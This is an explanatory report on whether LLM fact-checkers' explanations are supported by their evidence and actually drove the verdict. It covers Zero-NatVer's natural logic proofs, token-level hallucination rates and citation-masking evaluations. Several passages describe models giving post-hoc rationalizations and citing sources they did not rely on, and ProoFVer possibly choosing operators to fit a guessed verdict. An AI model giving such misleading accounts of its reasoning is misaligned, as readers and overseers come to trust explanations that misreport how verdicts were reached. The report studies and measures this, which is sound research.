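# Faithfulness of LLM fact-checkers' explanations to their evidence, and the effects of constrained decoding and post-hoc filtering

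## What an LLM fact-checker produces and what faithfulness means

Fact-checking means assessing whether a statement is true. Journalists at newspapers and specialist organisations such as PolitiFact mostly do it by hand, and *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a single claim can take a professional several hours or days. Researchers have therefore built programs that do part of the job. Many recent ones use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given.

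An LLM fact-checker compares a claim, the statement to check, with evidence, the text to check it against. A search component usually retrieves the evidence from a trusted collection such as Wikipedia. The fact-checker then returns a verdict: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to the less modest "true" and "false" because many systems never assess the evidence itself, so a claim can agree with a page that is wrong.

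*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a fact-checker named Zero-NatVer. One example in the paper is the claim that Charles Dickens published his novel *Oliver Twist* before *The Pickwick Papers*. The evidence dates *Oliver Twist* to 1837 and *The Pickwick Papers* to 1836, which refutes the claim, but a reader has to compare the two years to see this.

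A bare "refuted" gives the reader nothing to compare, which is one reason researchers want fact-checking programs to output an explanation as well. Guo and colleagues add that human fact-checkers have to convince readers of their interpretation of the evidence, and they cite work from 2012 on a "backfire" effect, in which simply calling a claim false strengthens belief in it. They consider displaying the retrieved evidence a weak baseline, because a justification should also show how the system used the evidence and what assumptions it relied on.

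Professionals ask for much the same. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents, and nine of them raised the need to verify what a tool reports. They wanted to see the sources, the specific passages that led to the verdict, and how the tool got from the evidence to the verdict. An American journalist would click through to every source to "make sure it says what the AI says it says". With only ten interviews, all in English, the study may not represent the profession, but the caution looks reasonable given how an earlier tool performed. In an evaluation that Warren and colleagues cite, journalists reported that the tool classified only 59% of claims accurately and that only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. Adding an explanation does not always help, either. Another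 study they cite found that two common kinds of explanation did not change lay readers' judgements of news stories, but made those readers more likely to follow the system when it was wrong.

### How a language model writes its answer

An LLM produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes in everything so far (the instructions, the claim, the evidence and the tokens it has already produced) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the step, until the model produces a token that marks the end. If x is the input and y₁, …, yₙ are the output tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product of these single steps:

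P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This procedure does not confine the output to the evidence. The evidence is part of x and makes some tokens more probable, but so do the patterns the model learned during training, which researchers call parametric knowledge because the model's parameters store it. Suppose a model has produced "*Oliver Twist* appeared in" and then produces "1837". The evidence contains that year, but so do many web pages about Dickens, and the output does not show which of the two raised the probability.

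If the model writes its verdict before its explanation, the text of the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. The explanation may still correctly describe what led to the verdict, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

### Support and reliance

Papers on language models use the word "faithful" for two properties that are easy to run together.

In one sense, faithfulness is a relation between two texts. In research on automatic summarisation, Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, call a summary unfaithful when its content is inconsistent with the source document. *Averaging Bias* (2026) has a stricter definition in its instructions for an automatic evaluator, which count a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. The instructions allow paraphrase but not new information, presumably even when it is true. This report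 calls this kind of faithfulness **support**, meaning that the evidence contains or implies the content of the explanation. **Hallucinated support** is text that a program presents as evidence but that the real evidence neither contains nor implies. Anyone can check for support by comparing the explanation with the evidence, without access to the model.

The other property concerns the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example of the danger, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. The judge takes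 the explanation for the model's reasoning and acts on it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) includes a similar warning from the researcher Camburu that an explanation can give the correct argument for an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached that answer.

For a fact-checker, the most important part of this second property is **reliance**, which means that the model's verdict depended on the evidence the explanation shows. Reliance is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition because a verdict could depend on that evidence even if the explanation gives a muddled account of how the model used it.

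A hypothetical example shows the difference between support and reliance. A model is given the claim that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, along with an encyclopedia entry listing her prizes of 1903 and 1911. It returns "supported" and explains that the entry lists two prizes. When run on the claim alone, it again returns "supported", because the fact appears often in its training data. The entry fully supports the explanation, but the model did not rely on it to reach the verdict.

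The reverse case, reliance without support, is easiest to construct with a claim that the model cannot have met in training. Suppose the claim is that the library in a small village closed in 2019, and the evidence is a council notice that the library lost its funding in March 2019. The model returns "supported" and explains that, according to the notice, the library closed in March 2019. Without the notice, the verdict changes to "not enough information", so the verdict depended on it. But the notice does not mention a closure, and a library can lose its council funding and stay open with volunteers. The explanation is therefore hallucinated support, even though the model used the document it cites.

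Support depends on meaning rather than matching words. If the notice had stated that the library shut its doors for good in March 2019, it would have supported the explanation without containing the word "closed". If it had instead mentioned the library's lost funding and a swimming pool that closed in March 2019, the model could have taken every word of its explanation from the notice and still been wrong about the library.

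Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, describe a fact-checker as a function that takes a claim c and a set of sentences S and returns a label l and a subset E of S, the sentences it cites. In a real case similar to the Curie one, they gave Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. The claim comes from FEVER, a standard collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. When they removed the one sentence that supported the claim, the model kept its verdict and cited a different sentence that did not support it. The usual scores would not have detected this, because they compare l with the correct label and E with the sentences that human annotators chose, and neither comparison tests whether l depended on E.

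*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for citations in general. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. A model can also cite a document that it did use but that does not contain the statement. The paper's definition of a faithful citation requires the document both to support the statement and to have causally influenced it. This is sensible for readers, since a good citation should meet both conditions, but less convenient for diagnosis, because a citation could fail on either one and fixing that failure may not fix the other.

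The people Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether a working fact-checker needs reliance. Three would have welcomed a clear explanation that they could show to readers, even if it did not match the tool's inner workings. The journalist who clicks through to every source worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Clicking through would not settle that worry, since it tests only support. The first view is easier to defend when a person checks every item, because a cited passage that refutes the claim does so however the model found it. That defence weakens once people trust verdicts they have not checked, because a model that answers from memory will also answer when its memory is out of date, and fresh evidence will not necessarily correct it.

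Reliance is also much harder to establish. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with it because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, but the highlighting shows nothing about how the model decides.

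There is also no agreed definition of a model's "reasoning process", so existing tests rely on assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason alike. Another is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning on them is similar. Tests that delete part of the input, as in the invented cases above, assume that some parts matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not vouch for the assumption of independence. They expect that no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, and call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps their definition and still treats validating such tests as an open problem, because the tests' conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

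### Free-text explanations, alignments and proofs

The possible errors also depend on the form of the explanation. The most familiar form is the **free-text explanation**, unrestricted prose that gives reasons for a verdict or for a step towards it. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, give a typical example. The claim is that in 2018 Facebook would donate a dollar for every share of a photograph of a sick boy. The evidence includes a passage stating that Facebook makes no donations based on shares, and another describing the post as a long-running scam. The model writes a paragraph that calls the claim false and cites passages by number after its main statements.

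The paragraph cannot be the reasoning behind the verdict, although it reads that way, because the model receives the verdict as part of its input. Xing and colleagues meant the explanation as a layer on top of a separate classifier. The prompt also tells the model to use all the passages it receives, so a citation may show only that the model followed the prompt, and it is no sign that the passage mattered to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg single out a similar design, a separate generator trained on human-written explanations, as one that favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. The problem persists in newer models. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithful Serum*, found that LLM explanations written after a decision often do not reflect the evidence behind it.

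An **alignment** is much smaller. The system splits the claim into chunks, usually of a few words each, and pairs each chunk with a piece of text from the evidence, called its alignment. An alignment is easier to check because it contains no argument, so a reader only has to find it in the evidence. When a language model generates the alignment token by token, the text may still not appear there. In Zero-NatVer, 12.4% of chunks had an alignment with at least one token that is not in the evidence.

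A **proof** labels each pair with a natural logic operator, which names the relation in meaning between the chunk and its alignment, such as equivalence or negation. Natural logic is a way of reasoning directly on the words of a sentence, without first translating it into formulas. The proof is the sequence of triples of chunk, alignment and operator, and the system computes the verdict from it. Zero-NatVer works this way, as did its predecessor, *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023). Zero-NatVer's model also writes a free-text explanation beside each alignment, but the proof doesn't include those explanations.

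Proofs have a clear advantage over free-text explanations written after the verdict, which can change completely without changing the verdict. The system computes the verdict from the proof's triples, so a different operator can produce a different verdict. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* presumably means this when it describes the justifications of natural logic systems as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn, however, that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. It needs verifying here because a language model still chooses the alignments and the operators, and it could choose an operator from what it learned about Dickens in training as easily as from the two dates it is given.

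## How Zero-NatVer builds a verdict from aligned pieces of claim and evidence

Zero-NatVer works in four stages. The first three produce the chunks, the alignments and the operators, and the fourth runs the operators through a small fixed program that returns the verdict. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos) uses a general-purpose LLM for the first three stages, without training it on proofs.

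Earlier systems of this kind needed such training. Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) trained ProoFVer on about 145,000 claims, with proofs that a program had assembled from dictionaries and databases. Aly and colleagues trained QA-NatVer on only 32 claims, but people had to write the proofs by hand, which takes some knowledge of natural logic.

### Chunking and alignment

In the first stage, the model receives only the claim and is prompted to split it into pieces that someone could check individually. At each step the model can only copy the next token of the claim or start a new line, so the pieces together always reproduce the original claim. The claim about Dickens becomes "Oliver Twist, a novel by Dickens", "was published before" and "The Pickwick Papers".

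At this step the model chooses only where to split the claim, but a bad split can hide a contradiction. In an example from Aly and colleagues, a claim describes an author as incapable of writing, and the evidence mentions that she also wrote four books. If "was incapable" and "of writing" are separate chunks, neither clearly conflicts with the evidence aligned to it, whereas the single chunk "was incapable of writing" does. QA-NatVer therefore also tries longer chunks, made by joining up to four neighbouring ones. Without them, its accuracy on FEVER fell from 64.0% to 56.3%. Zero-NatVer, by contrast, splits the claim once and keeps the result.

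In the second stage, the model receives the claim, the evidence and all the chunks. For each chunk, it writes an alignment and a free-text explanation of it. The alignment for "was published before" joins two fragments of the evidence, one with the date 1836 and one with 1837. In the explanation, the model calls this chunk refuted because *Oliver Twist* appeared after *The Pickwick Papers*. Zero-NatVer restricts the tokens the model can use in an alignment and then deletes any text that does not match the evidence, but it leaves the explanation unrestricted.

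A keyword search then checks each explanation for an alignment signal. It finds "supports" for the first chunk, "refutes" for the second, and nothing for the third, where the explanation only notes that both texts refer to the same entity.

The signal is included because the next stage gives the model only one chunk and its alignment, without the rest of the claim or the evidence. From "was published before" and two dated titles, the model cannot determine which book the claim puts first. During alignment, the model had the full claim and evidence, and the signal passes on some of what it inferred from them.

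### The operators

Natural logic compares meanings by comparing sets. Angeli and Manning (2014) explain in *NaturalLI* that a word's denotation is the set of things it refers to, so the denotation of "cat" is the set of all cats. A phrase such as "was published before" may be easier to picture as the set of situations in which it is true. In the table below, x is the set for the alignment, y is the set for the chunk, and U is everything under discussion.

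| Operator | Definition | Example: evidence, then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | "Born", "was born" |
| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | "cat", "animal" |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | "animal", "mouse" |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | "is not a short story", "is a short story" |
| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | "is a novel", "is a short story" |
| Independence | none of the above | "friendly", "cat" |

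Forward entailment means that the evidence is more specific than the claim, so it supports the claim. For example, evidence that someone owns a cat supports the claim that they own an animal. With reverse entailment, the evidence is too general to support the claim, as when the evidence says that someone owns an animal and the claim says that they own a mouse.

Negation and alternation both describe a conflict, but negation leaves no third possibility. Every text either is or isn't a short story (negation), but a text can be neither a novel nor a short story (alternation). The full theory has a seventh relation, cover, for overlapping sets that together make up U, such as "animal" and "nonhuman". Cover is rare. Krishna and colleagues use independence in its place, and Zero-NatVer's list also leaves it out.

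### Choosing an operator

In the third stage, Zero-NatVer first narrows the set of possible relations. After a "supports" signal, it chooses between equivalence and forward entailment. After a "refutes" signal, it chooses from negation, reverse entailment and alternation. Without a signal, it chooses from all five. If none of the available relations fits, it assigns independence.

For each operator under consideration, the system asks the LLM ten yes/no questions about the pair. For equivalence, one question is whether the chunk is a paraphrase of the alignment. For alternation, one is whether the first text excludes the second. The LLM wrote these question templates itself. The score of operator o for a pair a is a weighted average of the answers:

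s(o, a) = w₁ × QA(Yes | T₁, a) + … + w₁₀ × QA(Yes | T₁₀, a), where w₁ + … + w₁₀ = 1

T₁ to T₁₀ are the templates for that operator, and QA(Yes | Tᵢ, a) measures how strongly the model favours "yes" when the system fills template i with the pair. Using ten templates reduces the influence of any one wording. The weights depend on the model's confidence, which the system measures by going through the whole dataset once and recording, for each template, the log-likelihood of whichever answer the model prefers. The weighting doesn't use the correct answers, so a template that the model answers confidently but wrongly would also get a large weight.

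Zero-NatVer considers only operators that score above 0.5. Strong and colleagues chose this threshold because there are two possible answers and they had set aside no data for tuning it. When several operators pass, the system takes the first in a fixed order, regardless of score: equivalence, negation, forward entailment, reverse entailment, alternation. For example, if alternation scores 0.90 and negation 0.55 after a "refutes" signal, Zero-NatVer picks negation. QA-NatVer, which also uses yes/no questions, would pick the operator with the higher probability.

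### From operators to a verdict

The last stage uses a finite automaton and no language model. A finite automaton is a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. Here the states are the three verdicts and the symbols are the operators. The automaton starts at "supported" and moves according to the following table, where NEI means "not enough information". The state after the last operator is the verdict.

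| Current state | Equivalence | Forward entailment | Reverse entailment | Negation | Alternation | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | Supported | NEI | Refuted | Refuted | NEI |
| Refuted | Refuted | NEI | Refuted | Supported | NEI | NEI |
| NEI | NEI | NEI | NEI | NEI | NEI | NEI |

The table comes from Angeli and Manning, who derived it from the algebra of the set relations. For example, if x and y exclude each other, and z is the exact negation of y, then x lies inside z. An alternation followed by a negation therefore gives forward entailment, which is why the automaton returns to "supported". Angeli and Manning worked out such combinations for all seven relations and found that three states are enough to track whether the evidence establishes a sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

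Once the verdict becomes "not enough information", it cannot change, so one wrong operator can settle it early. Strong and colleagues give this as their reason for ranking the operators in a priority order. Equivalence and negation come first, which is a cautious choice because, as the table shows, they are the only operators that never lead from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information". The order also reflects a guess that equivalence is easier for a model to recognise than alternation. Strong and colleagues fixed the order before running their experiments and did not tune it.

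The Dickens claim goes through the automaton like this:

| Chunk | Alignment | Signal | Operator | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Twist, a novel by Dickens | Oliver Twist, published in 1837, is a novel … | supports | equivalence | supported |
| was published before | The Pickwick Papers, published in 1836, … Oliver Twist, published in 1837 | refutes | negation | refuted |
| The Pickwick Papers | The Pickwick Papers, published in 1836, is a novel … | none | equivalence | refuted |

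The verdict of "refuted" is correct, but the last operator is debatable. Both texts refer to the same book, which favours equivalence, but the alignment contains more information than the chunk, which favours forward entailment. If the system had chosen forward entailment, the automaton would have moved from "refuted" to "not enough information" despite the earlier contradiction. The first chunk's operator is debatable for the same reason, but either choice leaves the state at "supported".

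Negation causes a further difficulty because it reverses the direction of entailment. Angeli and Manning take an example from MacCartney, in which the evidence is "Stimpy is a cat" and the claim is "Stimpy is not a poodle". Changing "cat" to "dog" is an alternation, which moves the automaton to "refuted". Adding "not" is a negation, which moves it back to "supported". Changing "dog" to "poodle" replaces a general word with a specific one, which is normally reverse entailment and would move the automaton to "not enough information". But in a negated sentence it is forward entailment, because anything that is not a dog is also not a poodle. Angeli and Manning therefore add a step called projection, which swaps forward and reverse entailment in such contexts, so the automaton correctly stays at "supported".

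Zero-NatVer's four stages include no separate projection step. The operators go straight to the automaton, and the model chooses them without seeing the surrounding sentence. The system can still get such claims right if "not a poodle" stays together as one chunk, so the chunking affects whether the verdict is correct.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Krishna and colleagues describe ProoFVer as "faithful by construction" because the sequence of operators alone determines its verdict. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, gives the same reason. The argument applies equally to Zero-NatVer, since anyone with the proof and the transition table can recompute the verdict.

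The proofs also seem to help people who don't know natural logic. Krishna and colleagues asked 15 such people, all researchers or data scientists, to predict ProoFVer's verdicts, and replaced the operators in the proofs with plain English phrases. The participants were right 81.67% of the time with the proof and 69.44% with only the claim and the retrieved evidence. They found "not enough information" verdicts hardest to predict, and the proofs barely helped with those. In a smaller test by Aly and colleagues, people who saw the proofs correctly predicted 90% of QA-NatVer's verdicts and 76.9% of ProoFVer's.

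But the argument covers only the step from operators to verdict, not the model's choice of alignments and operators. According to *SoK*, a logical proof means nothing unless the formal version of the claim matches what a person wrote. The corresponding failure is "silent mistranslation". Natural logic avoids turning whole sentences into formulas, but the model still has to translate each pair of phrases into one of six labels, and it can also make mistakes there without any sign of an error.

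Krishna and colleagues include three cases in which a faithful proof leads to the wrong verdict:

- The claim is that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, and the evidence calls it a comedy drama. ProoFVer labels both parts of the claim as negations. The second negation cancels the first, so the automaton returns "supported".
- The claim is that North Vietnam existed only from 1934 to 1940, and the evidence gives 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer compares the years separately and outputs two alternations, which lead to "not enough information".
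- The claim is that people mistakenly attribute the song "Hot Right Now" to DJ Fresh, and the evidence names him as its producer. ProoFVer returns "supported", and its operators stay the same when "mistakenly" is deleted from the claim.

The operators for *Psych* and North Vietnam look reasonable individually, but combining them produces the error. In the song example, the operator itself is wrong. A reader who follows the proof closely can find the faulty step in each case, which is an advantage over a bare label.

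A correct verdict can also come with a wrong proof, which is harder to notice because nothing prompts the reader to look. Aly and colleagues had three people judge 114 operators from the proofs that ProoFVer and QA-NatVer produced for 20 claims on which the two systems agreed. The judges accepted 87.8% of QA-NatVer's operators and only 63.4% of ProoFVer's. Even when a claim chunk was identical to its aligned evidence, ProoFVer failed to choose equivalence in about 16% of cases. Yet ProoFVer, with its full training data, was more accurate on FEVER, at 78.5% against 70.3% for the best version of QA-NatVer.

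Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer learned shortcuts from its noisy training proofs. This is plausible because Krishna and colleagues, when building those proofs, discarded operator sequences that did not end at the correct verdict. A model trained on the remaining proofs could learn to guess the verdict from the claim and evidence as a whole, and then write operators that lead to it. The automaton would still derive the verdict from the operators, even though the model had chosen them to fit its guess. Nobody has shown that ProoFVer does this, but describing it as "faithful by construction" does not rule it out.

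QA-NatVer makes this harder by asking about each pair separately, but it still uses a judgement about the whole claim to select a proof. It constructs many candidate proofs, with different chunks, and ranks them by the sum of two scores. The first is the average probability of the proof's operators. The second is the probability the model assigns to the proof's verdict when it is shown the full claim and evidence and asked for a verdict directly. Without the second score, QA-NatVer's accuracy dropped from 64.0% to 60.3%, so the direct verdict improves the system by influencing which proof the reader sees.

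Zero-NatVer does not rank proofs in this way, but its alignment signals have a similar effect. They come from free-text explanations that the model writes while seeing the whole claim and evidence. If a chunk's signal is "supports", the system does not consider negation or alternation for it, so that chunk cannot turn "supported" into "refuted", however the model would have answered the questions. The proof includes the operator but omits the signal that limited the choice of operators.

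### Accuracy in 2024, and what came after

The main English test used four public datasets. Hover's claims were written for research and need several pieces of evidence to check. Climate-FEVER, PubHealth and SciFact contain real-world claims about climate, public health and science. With Llama3-8B, Zero-NatVer averaged 59.93% accuracy across the four, according to *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*. That was 8.96 points above the best natural logic system that had also not been trained on proofs.

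Asking the same Llama3-8B directly for a verdict worked slightly better, averaging 62.69%, which is 2.76 points higher than with the proof. That seems a small loss for a verdict that readers can trace, but it also means that breaking the problem into pieces did not improve this model's verdicts on average.

Strong and colleagues caution that the test data may have been in the model's training data, a problem known as data contamination. All four datasets date from 2020, well before Llama 3. Any contamination probably helped the direct question more than the proof, because a model that has memorized a claim's label can repeat it, but the label is less useful for deciding whether one phrase paraphrases another. The true loss from using the proof could then be smaller than 2.76 points, although the averages alone cannot show this.

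In a second comparison, the older systems kept their training on FEVER proofs and were tested on the new datasets. Zero-NatVer beat them on every dataset of real-world claims. Some of that lead may come from the underlying models, since ProoFVer's software could use nothing larger than BART (2019) and QA-NatVer ran on Flan-T5 (2022). The tests also covered claims in Danish, Chinese, Arabic, Russian and Ukrainian.

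*TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, extends the approach to tables and to claims that need arithmetic, which set relations cannot express. In one example, the claim is that Ortegal, a district in Spain, has a population larger than 12,000, and the evidence is a table with a separate figure for each municipality. TabVer has a language model write a question about that part of the claim and answer it with a calculation, here 3,945 + 1,126 + 1,363 + 5,804 = 12,238. It then assigns an operator to the pair "larger than 12,000" and "SUM 12,238", and the automaton works as before. With 64 training examples, TabVer reached 71.4% accuracy on the tables in the FEVEROUS dataset, 3.4 points more than the same language model trained as an ordinary classifier. So proofs do not always reduce accuracy, although TabVer is not directly comparable to Zero-NatVer because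 it uses training examples.

TabVer also shows how much judgement choosing an operator can involve. If a claim says Messi scored a hundred goals and the evidence gives 101, Aly and Vlachos would accept the claim on social media, where people round numbers, but reject it in a scientific article. The sets that the operator relates depend on the precision readers expect, which the transition table does not determine.

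Zero-NatVer seems to have no direct successor from 2025 or 2026. When *SoK* discusses natural logic in September 2026, its example is still ProoFVer.

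## How unsupported text in alignments and explanations is measured

In *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, Strong and colleagues obtained the 12.4% figure for Zero-NatVer by counting the chunks whose alignment had at least one unsupported token, meaning a token that occurs nowhere in the evidence.

### What the 12.4% counts

The figure describes the alignments as the model first wrote them, before Zero-NatVer deletes anything, and it leaves out the free-text explanations.

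The 12.4% rate comes from a restricted model. While the model writes an alignment, Zero-NatVer blocks every token that occurs in the claim but not in the evidence, such as "before" in the Dickens example. Without the block, the model could align the chunk "was published before" with itself, and so present the claim as its own evidence. The 12.4% therefore includes only cases with tokens found in neither text. An unrestricted model would probably have a higher rate, but this is not certain, because a model that cannot write "before" may write "earlier" instead, which is also missing from the evidence. Strong and colleagues ran Zero-NatVer without the restriction but reported only its accuracy.

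Some of the unsupported tokens may be harmless. The model is prompted to write "None" if the evidence has nothing relevant to a chunk, and that word will usually be absent from the evidence. The alignment for "was published before" also contains an ellipsis joining two fragments. Strong and colleagues do not state whether they excluded such cases, or whether "Born" and "born" count as the same token. The measure could also miss unsupported text, because a token can be part of a word or number. If a model's vocabulary splits "1838" into "183" and "8", the wrong year would count as supported whenever the evidence contained both pieces separately.

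Strong and colleagues give no breakdown of their alignment results by dataset. If they used the four English datasets, 4,000 of the 6,668 claims (60%) came from Hover and only 300 from SciFact. The rate for scientific claims could then be several times higher or lower than the overall 12.4% without changing that figure much.

The choice of unit also changes how large the problem looks. Strong and colleagues counted chunks, but a reader sees a whole proof, and one bad alignment can change its verdict. If a claim has four chunks, and each has a 12.4% chance of an unsupported token independently of the others, the probability that at least one is affected is

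1 − (1 − 0.124)⁴ = 1 − 0.876⁴ ≈ 0.41

so about 41% of such claims would be affected. For three chunks, as in the Dickens claim, the result is 33%. Independence is a convenient assumption and probably wrong, since the model writes all the alignments for a claim in one go, and evidence that lacks what one chunk needs may lack what the next one needs. If every claim had four chunks, the true share could be anywhere from 12.4%, with all the errors concentrated in the same claims, to 49.6%, with never more than one bad chunk per claim. Counting tokens would give a much smaller number. If every alignment had ten tokens and each affected one had a single unsupported token, only 1.24% of tokens would be unsupported.

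### What a token test catches and misses

The evidence in the running example dates *The Pickwick Papers* to 1836 and *Oliver Twist* to 1837. The table below applies the token test to four alignments that a model might write.

| Alignment | Are all its tokens in the evidence? | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Twist, published in 1837 | yes | yes |
| Oliver Twist, published in 1838 | no | no |
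| Oliver Twist, published in 1836 | yes | no |
| Oliver Twist came out in 1837 | no | yes |

The test gives the right answer for the first two. It wrongly passes the third because 1836 appears in the evidence, though as the date of the other book. This error could change the verdict, because if both novels seem to date from 1836, the alignment no longer shows which came first and so no longer contradicts the claim.

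The fourth alignment fails because "came" and "out" are not in the evidence, even though the sentence is correct. Zero-NatVer prompts the model for substrings of the evidence, so a paraphrase is still a kind of mistake, but it is not hallucinated support. The 12.4% therefore includes some supported alignments and misses some unsupported ones, so the true rate of hallucinated support could be higher or lower.

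A stricter test measures the share of quoted spans that appear verbatim in the source. It would catch the wrong year, because the evidence does not contain the exact phrase "Oliver Twist, published in 1836", but it would still reject the paraphrase. Word matching is therefore nearly useless for free-text explanations, which are mostly paraphrase, so researchers who study them have to compare meanings.

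### Hiding citations and asking readers to restore them

Researchers usually check a cited explanation one sentence at a time, asking whether each sentence is true according to the passage it cites. But many sentences make little sense alone. In the explanation of the claim about Facebook and the sick boy, one sentence begins "This increased visibility", and a reader needs the text before it to know what became more visible. Researchers could rewrite every sentence to stand by itself, but this takes a lot of work, and most don't do it.

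Xing and colleagues keep the explanation in one piece with a procedure called citation masking and recovery. The researchers pick one of the numbered evidence passages at random and delete its number from the explanation. An annotator then reads the claim, the verdict, the evidence and the explanation, and selects every sentence that should cite the chosen passage. There may be several such sentences or none. If R is the set of sentences that originally cited the passage, and A is the set the annotator selects, the scores are:

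precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the Facebook example, the masked passage states that Facebook does not donate based on shares, and the model cited it in one sentence. The annotator selects that sentence and a later one about how harmless such posts look at first, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.67.

Xing and colleagues applied this to 100 claims from PolitiHop, a collection of political claims with evidence. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2, all from 2023, wrote the explanations. They wrote one set from passages that people had selected and another from passages that the model itself had selected. Sixty-eight screened workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did the annotation, with five people per claim. The researchers describe the workers' agreement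 as moderate to good for the two GPT models. It was lowest for Llama 2, whose explanations were often noisy. The average F1 scores were:

| Model that wrote the explanation | Passages selected by people | Passages selected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Even the best score, 0.74, had a standard deviation of 0.31, so some explanations scored far lower. Some of Llama 2's errors were crude, such as copying citation numbers from the example in its instructions.

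Xing and colleagues conclude from the F1 of 0.74 that a good proportion of citations are unfaithful. That is likely, but F1 can also fall below 1 because annotators make mistakes, or because two passages make the same point and an annotator could reasonably match a sentence to either.

A high score does not show that the evidence supports the model's sentences, either. If the model had written that Facebook donates ten cents per share, an annotator would easily match that sentence to the passage about donations, the closest in topic, and the model would get full marks even though the passage contradicts the sentence. An invented sentence with no citation is never in R, so it can lower the score only if an annotator wrongly selects it. The procedure is therefore good at finding citations to the wrong passage but weaker at finding sentences that misreport the right one.

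### Replacing the annotators with models

Human annotation is slow, so Xing and colleagues also tried using LLMs and natural language inference (NLI) models as annotators. The LLMs received much the same instructions as the human workers. NLI models predict whether one text entails another, meaning that anyone who accepts the first should accept the second.

The researchers measured each automatic annotator's agreement with the human annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4 reached 0.65, five other LLMs scored between 0.51 and 0.59, and the two NLI models scored 0.34 and 0.29. The LLMs saw the whole explanation but the NLI models saw only one sentence at a time, so the NLI models' low scores may reflect missing context more than how well they judge entailment.

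With LLMs as annotators, Xing and colleagues could mask every passage in turn. They then counted the explanations with accurate citations throughout, using an F1 of 0.6 as the pass mark. When GPT-4 judged its own explanations, 31% passed when people had selected the passages and 9% when GPT-4 had. From this and similar results, they conclude that evidence selected by people is essential for better explanations.

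That conclusion calls for caution, partly because the percentages depend heavily on the judge. For the same GPT-4 explanations based on passages selected by people, 66% passed with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 19% with Mistral, a small open model. The choice of unit also matters, because an explanation with more passages has more chances to fail. People selected 3.16 passages per claim on average, and GPT-4 selected 5.07. If each passage passed independently at the same rate, a 31% pass rate over 3.16 passages would mean about 69% per passage, and at that rate only about 15% of explanations with 5.07 passages would pass. The larger number of passages could therefore explain most of the fall from 31% to 9%.

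For GPT-4's explanations, the human annotators also disagreed with the conclusion. They scored these explanations higher with the model's own passages (0.74) than with passages selected by people (0.63). Xing and colleagues suggest that checking only one passage per claim hid the advantage of human selection. But GPT-4 also checked one passage per claim when it acted as annotator, and it scored the explanations higher with the passages selected by people (0.69 against 0.62). So at least part of the difference comes from human and machine annotators judging differently, which is consistent with an alpha of 0.65.

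### Detectors trained to judge support

Researchers can train a smaller model for this task instead of prompting a general LLM. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that takes a document and a statement and returns a label, "faithful" or "hallucinated", with a short explanation. A statement is faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. It is hallucinated if the document contradicts it or gives no way to verify it.

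This tests for support, which addresses both weaknesses of the token test. A detector that judged correctly would accept "*Oliver Twist* came out in 1837" and reject the same sentence with 1836 or 1838. But a detector can misjudge support, whereas a token test is always right about the narrow property it checks.

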